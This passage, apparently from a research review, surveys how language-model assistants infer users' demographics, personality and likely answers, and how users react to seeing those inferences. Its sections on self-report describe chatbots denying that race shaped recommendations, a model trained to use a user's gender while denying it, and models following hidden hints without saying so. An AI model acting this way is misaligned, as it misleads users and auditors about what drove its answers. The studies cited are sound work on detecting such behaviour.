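Many of the errors were easy to repair. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements and sent the attributes it flagged back to the extraction model for revision. In a trial with 250 attributes, the acceptance rate rose from 58% to above 90%. The classifier caught 93% of the problem attributes, although only 59% of those it flagged had a problem. These error rates are reasonable here because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary revision. They would be much harder to defend in a system that used its flags to decide,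 for example, which users to send to a crisis line.

### Facts about real people

The best-known figure for how well language models infer personal facts is 85.5%, the share of GPT-4's first guesses that were right in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The study asked nine models to infer eight attributes of 520 Reddit users from their comments. GPT-4's first-guess accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time overall. A small clue could be enough, as when GPT-4 worked out that a writer lived in Melbourne from a comment about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work.

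Those users had not told the researchers who they were, so the researchers inferred the attributes from the comments and kept only the 1,066 labels they were at least fairly certain of. GPT-4 was therefore scored on only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 520 users). The 85% is how often it agreed with careful human readers when the text contained enough clues for them to label an attribute.

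For some time, researchers couldn't do much better with chatbot data. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) noted in *Beyond PII* that the available conversation datasets did not record users' true attributes, and they used synthetic comments in their own survey. The 240 American participants were only slightly better than chance at predicting which attributes a model could infer from a text.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who had also reported their age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users stated such details outright, then had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, guess all three.

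| Group | Share of the group the model identified | Share of the model's guesses for this group that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 76% |
| Men | 89% | 79% |
| Aged 18–24 | 69% | 60% |
| Aged 25–34 | 51% | 53% |
| Aged 35–44 | 35% | 36% |
| Aged 45 and over | 0% | 0% |
| Brazil | 81% | 98% |
| India | 95% | 88% |
| Nigeria | 75% | 99% |
| Pakistan | 53% | 98% |

The model classified gender correctly for about 76% of participants. Two thirds of the participants were men, so calling everyone male would have scored 66%. The conversations did help, but most of the errors were on women, and the model classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

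Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's written explanations and found four recurring assumptions: technical topics suggested a man, technical skill suggested a Westerner, fluent English suggested an American, and contemporary interests suggested a young person. These assumptions act like base rates taken from another population. They may work well enough for the typical writer in a model's training data, but they fail for a woman in Lahore who debugs Linux servers.

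The base rate also affects how often a guess of "woman" is right. In a group that was 34% female, the model was right 76% of the time when it made that guess. If it made errors at the same rates in a group that was 18% female, it would be right only about 57% of the time. An assistant could apply a confidence figure from one country or product to another without anyone noticing that it was no longer accurate.

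### Personality and mood

Studies of personality usually compare a model's scores with a person's own answers to a questionnaire on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They report a correlation r, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. For a single person, a correlation is worth less than it sounds. Even the best prediction from the model's scores has a typical error of

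√(1 − r²)

times the error from guessing that everyone is average. On Facebook posts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 achieved correlations of 0.29 to 0.33, as *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) recounts. At 0.33, the error is only about 6% smaller than it would be without reading any posts.

Initial results from interviews were no better. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), Zhu, Jin and Coifman used interviews in which 518 people talked about recent experiences. The highest correlation between the models' scores and any questionnaire item was 0.27. Yet when the researchers ran one of the models again on the same interviews, it gave nearly the same scores. So if a user asks an assistant about their personality twice and gets the same answer, the repetition is little evidence that the answer is true.

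Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) report better results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had seven models score personality from streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with people's self-reports about as well as ratings by people who know them usually do, or better. Averaging several models' scores worked best.

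*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 108 people spent about a minute each day describing the day's most significant event. Six models rated the transcripts for problems such as anxiety, withdrawal and impulsiveness. The ratings' average correlation with self-reports was 0.42 when the researchers compared different people, and 0.28 when they tracked changes in the same person from day to day. Correlations of this size reduce prediction error by about 9% and 4% respectively, compared with guessing the average. An assistant that comments on a user's mood tonight is attempting the harder task of tracking changes within one person.

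The diary studies also used material that made inference easier. Participants described what had happened and how they felt, whereas most people give an assistant a spreadsheet problem or an unfinished cover letter.

Training on labelled examples can help considerably. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used the same 518 interviews and found that GPT-5 mini still gave weak and inconsistent results from a prompt alone. A version of GPT-4.1 mini trained on four fifths of the interviews reached a correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness on the rest, which would cut the error by about 30%. However, the interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis among others, and the questions differed between studies. A trained model could therefore detect which study a person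 came from and predict that group's average, which would raise the correlation even if the model had learned little about the individual.

A low average error can hide the same weakness. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four older models, including GPT-4, read individual Facebook users' posts and fill in a 60-item questionnaire as those users would. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more text did not reliably help. They did best on people near the middle of each scale, where most people are. They often gave strongly introverted or anxious users scores close to the average, although a personality inference would matter most for these users.

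### Predicting one person's answers

Researchers call a language model a *digital twin* when they give it a person's data and ask it to respond as that person would. The most encouraging results come from Park and colleagues, who built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these twins scored 0.83 on questions from a large American social survey, and 0.86 when they also had survey answers.

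These scores are normalised. People don't always give the same answer two weeks later, so Park and colleagues divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the twin scores 0.85. Twins given only a person's demographics, such as age and sex, scored 0.74. The interviews therefore improved accuracy, but by much less than a score of 0.83 suggests by itself.

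The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains more than 500 survey answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that LLM digital twins based on these answers predicted held-back answers with 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers checked.

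In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the width of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.83.

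| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers took people almost two and a half hours to give, and they raised accuracy by only 0.014 over having no information about the person. Most of the apparent success came from knowing how people in general tend to answer. If most people choose 5 or 6 on a question, a model that predicts 5 for everybody will be close for nearly all of them, but it won't identify who chose 2.

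The correlations show this better because Peng and colleagues calculated them across people, separately for each outcome. These correlations measure whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Park and colleagues found a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions within each person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting the most popular answer to each question.

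The twins were imprecise even as stand-ins for a population. Their average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error you would expect from surveying ten people. Their answers also varied less than real people's did.

Some of this may reflect how the models use the data. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 nano a learned selection of each person's survey answers instead of the full transcript. Exact matches rose from 57% to 62% in one wave of the survey and from 56% to 63% in another. Irrelevant facts about a person evidently make predictions less accurate, which could also affect assistants that load everything they remember into each conversation.

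A twin's confidence is also somewhat informative about its accuracy. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), twins of crowd workers missed the workers' answers by an average of 1.22 points on a seven-point scale. When the model's confidence was above 75%, the average miss was 0.97, which implies about 1.5 for the remaining answers. An assistant could use its confidence to decide when to ask the user instead of guessing. But the high-confidence answers were still off by about one point on average, so high confidence here didn't mean that the twin matched the person's answer exactly.

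### Which inferences hold up

Inferences are most accurate when the text contains specific evidence for them. Someone who writes in Portuguese and mentions prices in reais probably lives in Brazil. Models can also infer interests and broad types of work fairly well. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek identified interests from social media posts with 69–76% accuracy and broad occupations with 68–78%. Accuracy fell to 56–62% for narrower occupations. It is therefore safer to infer that a user works in healthcare than that they are a radiographer, and the broader inference is often just as useful.

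Inferences about income and politics are less accurate. Zaman and Garimella tested further attributes on 212 of their Indian participants, using weighted F1, a score that combines the two kinds of success in the table above and has a maximum of 1. Inferences from ChatGPT histories scored 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for voting preference. India is about 80% Hindu, so if the participants resembled the country, guessing "Hindu" for everyone would also have scored 0.71 for religion.

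Among psychological inferences, those about general distress have the best support. They had the highest correlations in the diary study, 0.61 between people and 0.43 from day to day. There is little evidence for inferring other traits from ordinary chats, and the least for users furthest from average.

Predictions of what a particular person will do have the least evidence to support them. Most digital-twin studies test predictions of survey answers, and Park and colleagues' twins did worse on economic games (0.66), where people make choices about money, than on the social survey. Wright and colleagues found that their models' personality scores predicted daily behaviour, but this was a pattern across many people. It would give an assistant very little basis for telling Alice that she would work through her fever.

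## Can an assistant say truthfully what it has inferred?

Suppose Alice asks why the draft of her sick-leave email is so apologetic, and whether the assistant assumed she was under pressure. A truthful answer must describe what shaped the draft, even if the assistant's assumption about her was wrong. For example, if the assistant mistook her for a nurse, it answers truthfully by saying that it thought she was one.

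The assistant's reply may not match the actual cause of its wording, for several reasons. The word "fever" might make apologetic phrases more likely because sick-leave emails in the training text tend to be apologetic. In that case, there would be no conclusion about Alice for the assistant to report. The assistant might also reply that it assumed nothing about her even though its internal activity represents her as under pressure. Or it might explain that managers expect an apology, a reason it came up with only because she asked.

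### Asking whether race played a part

In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta about 120,000 synthetic requests for advice on where to study or live in the United States. Some requests stated the user's race, for example by adding "keep in mind, I am Black". Others implied it by mentioning an association, such as volunteering with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, or by using features of a dialect. Baseline requests gave no sign of race.

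For each answer, the researchers looked up what share of the people at the recommended universities or in the recommended neighbourhoods belonged to the user's race, and averaged the shares. Stating a race changed the recommendations most, except for White users, whose results stayed close to the baseline. Associations had a smaller but consistently significant effect. Dialect had very little effect, and only some of its results were significant.

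The researchers then asked each chatbot, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The chatbots usually answered yes if a Black, Hispanic or Asian user had stated their race, but did so at most 7.7% of the time if the request had only implied it. The table gives the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the chatbots recommended to Black users.

| Chatbot | Answered that race played a part | Answered that it did not | Baseline, no race revealed |
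|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 17.1% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.8% | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% |

If every denial had been true, the middle column would match the baseline. It is three to seven points higher, so some denials left out something that had changed the recommendations. Many others may have been accurate, because the column also includes requests in dialect, which hardly changed anything. There was almost no gap when Black users asked GPT-4o Mini about universities, where the average share was 11.18% with a denial and 11.17% at baseline.

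The chatbots' answers were somewhat informative, since they admitted the influence of race mostly where the recommendations were most skewed. But anyone who read the user's request and the list of neighbourhoods could have made the same judgement.

It is also possible that race itself wasn't the cause. A chatbot might recommend certain neighbourhoods because the organisation the user mentioned works there, without classifying the user as Black. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) gives this reading some support. It found that different cues for the same group change a model's behaviour in different ways, and that the difference between two groups can reverse depending on the cue. "Your race played no part" could then be literally true and still mislead a user who wants to know why the chatbot recommended those neighbourhoods.

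### Newer models

These chatbots date from 2024, and Kantharuban and colleagues warn that later training could change the results. Implied identity still influenced recommendations in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026), which compared matched conversations with and without demographic cues across five models. The changes in recommendations correlated with a signal in the models' internal activity (up to 0.87). Removing the signal often suppressed a cue's influence better than telling the model to ignore demographics. An assistant's agreement to disregard a user's background is therefore weak evidence that it has done so.

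Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, studied a different cue, the user's identity. Coding tools may include the user's email address in the model's input, and models can recognise some authors from their style alone. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, or to belong to certain AI organisations, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report lower confidence about their own behaviour. The effects varied between models and between individuals. According to a summary by Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, the models rarely put this awareness into words. That fits the pattern in the race study, although recognising a famous researcher is very different from guessing a stranger's race.

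### Spoken estimates and internal readings

Another way to test an assistant's account is to compare it with a reading of its network. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a project published on a forum, did this for age, using a small Llama model and 600 of the role-played conversations that Chen and colleagues had used for their dashboard. Probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, sorted users into children, adolescents, adults and older adults with up to 95% accuracy. They also detected changes of user. The reading changed at once when a mother announced that she was taking over from her son, and it usually changed within a turn or two when there was no announcement.

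The model's stated estimates were much worse. When the experimenter asked which of the four age groups the user belonged to, the model overwhelmingly answered "child". In a second test, the experimenter gave each group a random six-character code and asked the model to include the right one in its reply. Accuracy was again low, and highest for children.

The project's interpretation is that the model has this knowledge but can't retrieve it, though there are more ordinary explanations. "Child" came first in the list of options, and small models often choose an option because of its position. The code-word task also requires the model to follow an awkward instruction, which a model of this size could fail to do even if it had no trouble identifying the user's age.

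Steering the network towards the correct age group improved both the spoken estimates and the code words, and steering it away made performance worse. This shows that the report depends on this part of the network's activity. But the experimenter had to know the user's age to choose the direction, so the steering supplied the answer, and the result doesn't show that this activity already encoded the right answer before the steering.

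High probe accuracy on Chen and colleagues' conversations also can't establish that a model has an internal picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the user attributes in those conversations from short sequences of words and letters, without a language model. Its accuracy was 91% to 98%, about the same as the original probes'. The text itself can reveal the attribute. For example, a role-played child writes about dinosaurs, and a classifier can pick that up. The steering experiments are better evidence that a model has an internal picture of its user.

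A model may be unable to report information even when that information is certainly inside its network. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model called OLMo nine numbered sentences, altered its internal activity while it processed one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model itself was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. The released model was right 89.6% of the time, but this fell to 37.7% when the researchers altered the activity at a different layer.

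Before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe was already right 37.2% of the time, yet we wouldn't say that a random network knows which sentence changed. Likewise, the fact that a probe can recover a user's gender isn't enough to make an assistant's statement "I don't know your gender" false. The information also has to influence what the assistant does.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, build that requirement into their measure. They ask a model a question whose answer depends on an assumption about the user, such as where to renew a driving licence. If the model recommends an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They call this assumption a *revealed belief*, and trained a second model, a decoder, to predict such beliefs from the first model's internal activity.

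On real conversations with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the decoder matched the revealed belief about gender 73% of the time. It was right about the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the decoder was right about the user's gender 47% of the time. The model's own answers were right 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with a multiple-choice question.

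Guessing "male" or "female" would score far higher than 6%, so the larger model was probably avoiding the question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking models what they assume may become less reliable as models become more capable. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and a decoder that is right 47% of the time is not a strong alternative. But training a model to be careful about gender could well change its answers without changing its assumptions.

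### Denials and invented reasons

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) deliberately produced such a mismatch. The researchers trained a model on first-person questions with answers that always suited a user of one gender, and also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. Most of the answers looked harmless, so the secret was hard to discover by reading them. The experiment shows that a model can consistently both use a fact about the user and deny knowing it, but provides no evidence that commercial assistants behave this way.

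A developer could accidentally cause a milder version of this problem by training an assistant not to mention sensitive traits. Holmov and colleagues point out that an assumption may still influence the assistant's responses when the assistant doesn't state it, and may be harder to inspect.

In other experiments, researchers plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct answer came first in every example in the prompt. It reports that models followed the pattern when answering new questions but generally gave other reasons for their choices. In later work, researchers hid hints in the prompt, and models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. Similarly, in classic psychology experiments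 by Nisbett and Wilson, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

### How far introspection goes

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activity, rather than giving the model a hint, and asked whether it noticed anything. In some scenarios, models detected the addition and named the concept, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Lindsey concludes that current models have some functional awareness of their internal states.

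Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think the evidence doesn't show that models observe their own internal states. They added a condition in which text in the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, without any tampering with its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported tampering anyway, even after the researchers had told them how to distinguish the two cases. The models may therefore have detected only that something was unusual. In a separate test, models had to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Classifiers given only the input text did as well or better, so success didn't require introspection.

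*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to Lindsey's view. It uses four criteria that Lindsey proposed for a model's report on its internal state. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state, so that changing the state changes the report. The state must influence the report internally, which rules out a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output. The report must also come from a representation of the state itself. The study found evidence for all four in experiments that artificially changed a model's activity.

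An assistant could easily fail the third criterion with Alice. It might reread its draft, notice three apologies and conclude that it must have assumed she was under pressure. This could be a good guess, but Alice's sister could make it from the same draft.

Asking for a number doesn't solve the problem. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their own states, such as how interested or focused they were, from 0 to 9 throughout 100 conversations each, and compared the ratings with probes for the same states. Where ratings and probe readings were significantly related, readings taken before the question explained an average of only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for readings taken after it.

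Asking the question changed the state, moving the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. Ratings of a state were more closely related to that state's probe than to the other three probes in only 9 of 32 cases. The models ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the larger ones did no better on either count.

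These ratings concerned the models' own states, not their beliefs about users, and probes for something like "interest" are imperfect. Still, the same problem could arise when a user asks an assistant how sure it was, on a scale of 0 to 9, that she was stressed. The assistant may report an estimate that the question helped to create.

### Lists, readouts and the assistant's own account

Researchers can try to read an assistant's inferences from its internal activity instead of asking it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in plain language and a second to reconstruct the activity from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more of the activity the description must have captured.

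The method helped Anthropic explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The readouts suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a non-native speaker well before it wrote a word in the other language. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the word to champagne. They traced the behaviour to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

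The readout needed that confirmation, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it also produces false claims about the input text at a substantial rate. They put more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur across neighbouring words. Holmov and colleagues tested another kind of readout, probes trained on explicit statements about users. The probes scored 0.99 on similar statements, but only about 0.4 on the beliefs that models formed in natural conversations (1 is perfect). Their own method scored around 0.7, but it is trained on the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so it could also learn to reproduce any evasions in those answers.

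For now, external readouts are most useful to developers and auditors, who can change the model's internal activity and check whether the answer changes. A user without that access would struggle to dispute a fluent description of what the model has supposedly inferred about her.

A list of inferences with the supporting messages attached is the most trustworthy form of disclosure for users, as long as the assistant claims no more than the list can show. The user can check that she wrote the messages and judge whether they support the inferences. Judging by their low error rates in the MirageBench test, models are fairly good at producing such lists, but they were much less reliable at auditing their own finished answers. The list is stronger evidence of what shaped an answer if the system recorded the inferences before using them, because the provider can then delete an entry, regenerate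 the answer and compare the two. Even then, the model may have made other inferences that are not on the list.

An assistant's account of itself is least trustworthy when it explains why it answered as it did. It can truthfully tell Alice that she mentioned a fever and offered to send the client handoff, and that this could suggest pressure to keep working. If it adds that this is why the draft is apologetic, she can test the claim by turning memory off and asking for the email again in new conversations, with and without the offer. She would need several drafts of each kind because the wording varies between attempts anyway.

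## How do people react when they are shown what an assistant has inferred?

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences from their own chat histories. The system that produced the inferences about Alice processed up to 100 of each person's most recent conversations. Participants browsed the results for about fifteen minutes and could trace each inference back to the messages behind it. They then picked one that stood out in each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals. For each category, the system added the most sensitive inference they had not picked. This gave 215 inferences in total, twelve per person except for one participant who had eleven.

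### Mostly curious, sometimes uncomfortable

Participants rated their comfort with each inference from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.97. On a mood questionnaire immediately afterwards, "interested" averaged 4.33 and "upset" 1.67. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal. Yet 14 of the 18 rated their comfort with at least one inference as 1 or 2. One woman read an inference about how she persevered under strain, drawn from her chats about caregiving and a heavy course load. It reminded her of a hard time, and she was taken aback by how much she had told OpenAI.

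Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. These 23 inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 4.82 for the 82 that participants rated lowest on both counts. The 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17. With the surprising ones, people objected less to the inference itself than to how the system could have made it. One participant didn't dispute the system's description of her as possibly isolated, but she had never expected it to infer that from her earlier chats.

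The data can't show whether warning people in advance would make intrusive inferences more acceptable. The inferences people found unsurprising were different from the ones that surprised them, and may have been milder in other ways.

Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate. Fifteen of these still made them uncomfortable, including one about legal records that touched on a participant's gender identity and another that revealed unpublished research. Participants also considered 23 of the accurate inferences not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

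Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the about 34 inferences they rated as inaccurate, or roughly two thirds, compared with 9% of the accurate ones. In one case, the system mistook a detail in a pasted job description for a fact about the applicant. In others, it got someone's name wrong or treated a single request as a habit. People generally wanted to correct or remove errors like these, but when an inference was accurate but unwelcome, some were content to limit who else could use it.

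### Who may use the inferences

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference.

| Type of inference | The AI platform, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target ads | Third-party tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |

They explained the gap by saying they had chosen to deal with the platform and got something in return. Even the nine participants with high general concern about privacy gave the platform an average of 3.56.

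Participants rated each recipient of the inferences with only one use, so the ratings can't show whether they objected to advertisers having the inferences or to the inferences being used for advertising. This matters because ChatGPT now shows ads. The 3.75 rating is for a platform that uses inferences to improve conversations, so it isn't evidence of consent to a platform that uses them to sell things. The rating for third-party tools is also uncertain, since about half the participants found the idea too abstract to distinguish from advertising.

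Contrary to the general pattern, one participant found visible ads less intrusive than an assistant that changes how it talks to users. Most unstated inferences affect users by changing how the assistant talks to them.

The 18 participants were American, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and 15 of them used language models every day. People who worry a lot about their chats are less likely to upload them to a research tool. The system's inferences may differ from any that ChatGPT draws, and the selection favoured striking and sensitive ones, so the accuracy rate doesn't describe a typical inference. Perhaps most importantly, the participants had come to look at inferences, and someone who has asked for help with an email may be less curious about a remark on her personality.

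### Imagined profiles and visible ones

People interviewed about assistant memory were more anxious. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT. Some believed its memory lasted only as long as a conversation, and others that their chats went straight into the model's training data. Several admitted they didn't know how it worked. People who think the assistant forgets everything after each conversation may well tell it more.

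The interviewees liked not having to repeat themselves, and one looked forward to the closeness of talking to someone who knows you. They were uneasy about the system making inferences about them, which one compared to "running naked". Another wanted to know whether it had inferred private information and how confident it was. Some wanted to be able to delete inferences, although one doubted that deleting a memory on screen would remove it from the company's database.

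The two groups of 18 differed in country, age and what they were reacting to. Monteiro and colleagues' participants saw a list of inferences about themselves, while the Chinese interviewees mostly imagined what a system might conclude. A real list, with its dull entries about hobbies and work habits, may be less alarming than an imagined one. Testing this would require interviewing the same people before and after they saw their own lists.

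Attitudes also vary within one country. Wang and colleagues told their American participants which attribute a model could infer from each of four texts. Of these participants, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four, and 28% were not concerned about any. The texts were synthetic, so participants were not reacting to inferences about themselves.

People had similarly mixed reactions to advertising profiles. Monteiro and colleagues recount that people who saw what advertisers and platforms had inferred about them were often surprised, and found the profiles both useful and creepy. In one earlier study, seeing Google's record of their activity made people less concerned. That is an improvement only if they had been more worried than they needed to be, because a dashboard can reassure people without changing what the company does with the data.

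People also react to profiles they haven't been shown. Taina Bucher interviewed 25 Facebook users who had tweeted about their confusion or dissatisfaction with its news feed. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one complaint was that Facebook seemed to think the user was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight". Bucher sought out people who had already complained, so the interviews don't measure how common such feelings are. But they show that users can feel judged, perhaps for conclusions the company never drew, even when it keeps its inferences to itself.

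### Does agreement show that an inference is right?

The obvious way to check an inference about a user, asking them whether it is true, can be very unreliable. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading, ambitions and ideals. A week later, he gave each student a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same thirteen statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

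The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. Thirty-four gave it 4 or 5, and the average was about 4.3. They then marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 on average. All but one agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

The students rated the sketch as a whole more favorably than its separate statements. Sixteen gave it a perfect 5, but only two had accepted every statement in it. All but one also gave the questionnaire a 4 or 5 as a test of personality, although their answers to it were not used to write the sketches.

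The tendency to accept vague, general descriptions as personal ones is called the *Barnum effect*, after the showman P. T. Barnum. The students may have been right about themselves, since nearly everybody is self-critical at times. But Forer objected that such a statement fits most people, so it can't be used to distinguish one person from another. A student's agreement with it is no evidence that the test or the psychologist has identified anything about that student.

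Like the divorce detector's flag, a user's "yes" is weak evidence if it would be about as likely when the inference was false. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that a user has an unusually strong fear of failure. If 95% of people with such a fear would agree with the description, but so would 80% of everyone else, a "yes" raises the probability only to about 54%. A "no" is much more informative and lowers it to 20%. Hardly anyone would agree with a claim such as "you have a daughter" if it were false, so a "yes" to that leaves little doubt.

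Accuracy figures for systems that infer things about their users often rest on personal validation, in which people judge statements about themselves. Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated 77% of inferences as accurate, and the figure for the General User Model's propositions about people's email was 76%. Such figures are more trustworthy for concrete claims, such as an invitation to a friend's wedding, than for claims about character. Forer recommended judging statements one at a time and checking whether the confirmed ones differ between people. Researchers could do this by mixing in inferences from a stranger's chats. If users accepted those almost as often as ones from their own chats, the acceptance rate would be little evidence that the system was accurate.

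### Deference to an algorithm

Forer's students trusted a psychologist they knew, but people can show similar trust in software, even when it describes their own feelings. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker had people test an algorithm that supposedly judged how positive or negative their emotional writing was. Its responses were random, but the researchers found that users were prone to trust it far more than they should have.

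In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people invented predictions about how they would invest. Participants first answered questions about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. Each then received predictions supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants got favourable predictions and half got unfavourable ones.

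In the study's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree, the estimated validity rating for a favourable AI prediction was 5.10 out of 7. Astrological predictions were rated 0.66 points lower, and predictions from personality psychology were rated about the same as the AI's. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's, and the study found no evidence that thinking more analytically made people more sceptical. Since nobody received a genuine prediction, the results can't show whether people would find genuine predictions more convincing than fake ones.

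Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower for validity than favourable ones. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a thesis from the same project, reports that favourable predictions also seemed more personalised, reliable and useful. How users judge an inference therefore depends partly on whether they like it. An assistant that kept the inferences users accepted and dropped the ones they rejected could end up with a profile that satisfied users because it flattered them.

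Showing people how a system works may not correct this. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied a working emotion detector. Seeing how it worked led some participants to think it was more accurate and others to think it was less so. Even a list of the messages behind an inference could make a weak inference look well founded.

### Predictions that change what they predict

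Telling someone what she is likely to do can change what she does. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that brings about its own truth, and argues that a record of true predictions can therefore be misleading. If an assistant tells a user that she rarely finishes projects, and she gives up on one because of this, the prediction will seem more accurate than it was.

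The strongest evidence that disclosure can have this effect is an experiment in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023). Participants played borrowers in a game with real money at stake. An investor has 10 units of money and can either keep them or hand them to the borrower. If handed over, the money is tripled to 30 units, and the borrower can return any amount.

In Bauer and Gill's experiment, participants decided how many units to return to an investor. They first filled in a questionnaire, and a machine-learning model used twelve of their traits to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. In the main condition, participants heard that the investor had seen the prediction. Before learning their own prediction, they said how much they would return if the model had predicted generosity and how much if it had predicted selfishness. Bauer and Gill then compared how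 the same person responded to accurate and inaccurate predictions. Inaccurate predictions shifted people's behaviour towards what the model had predicted.

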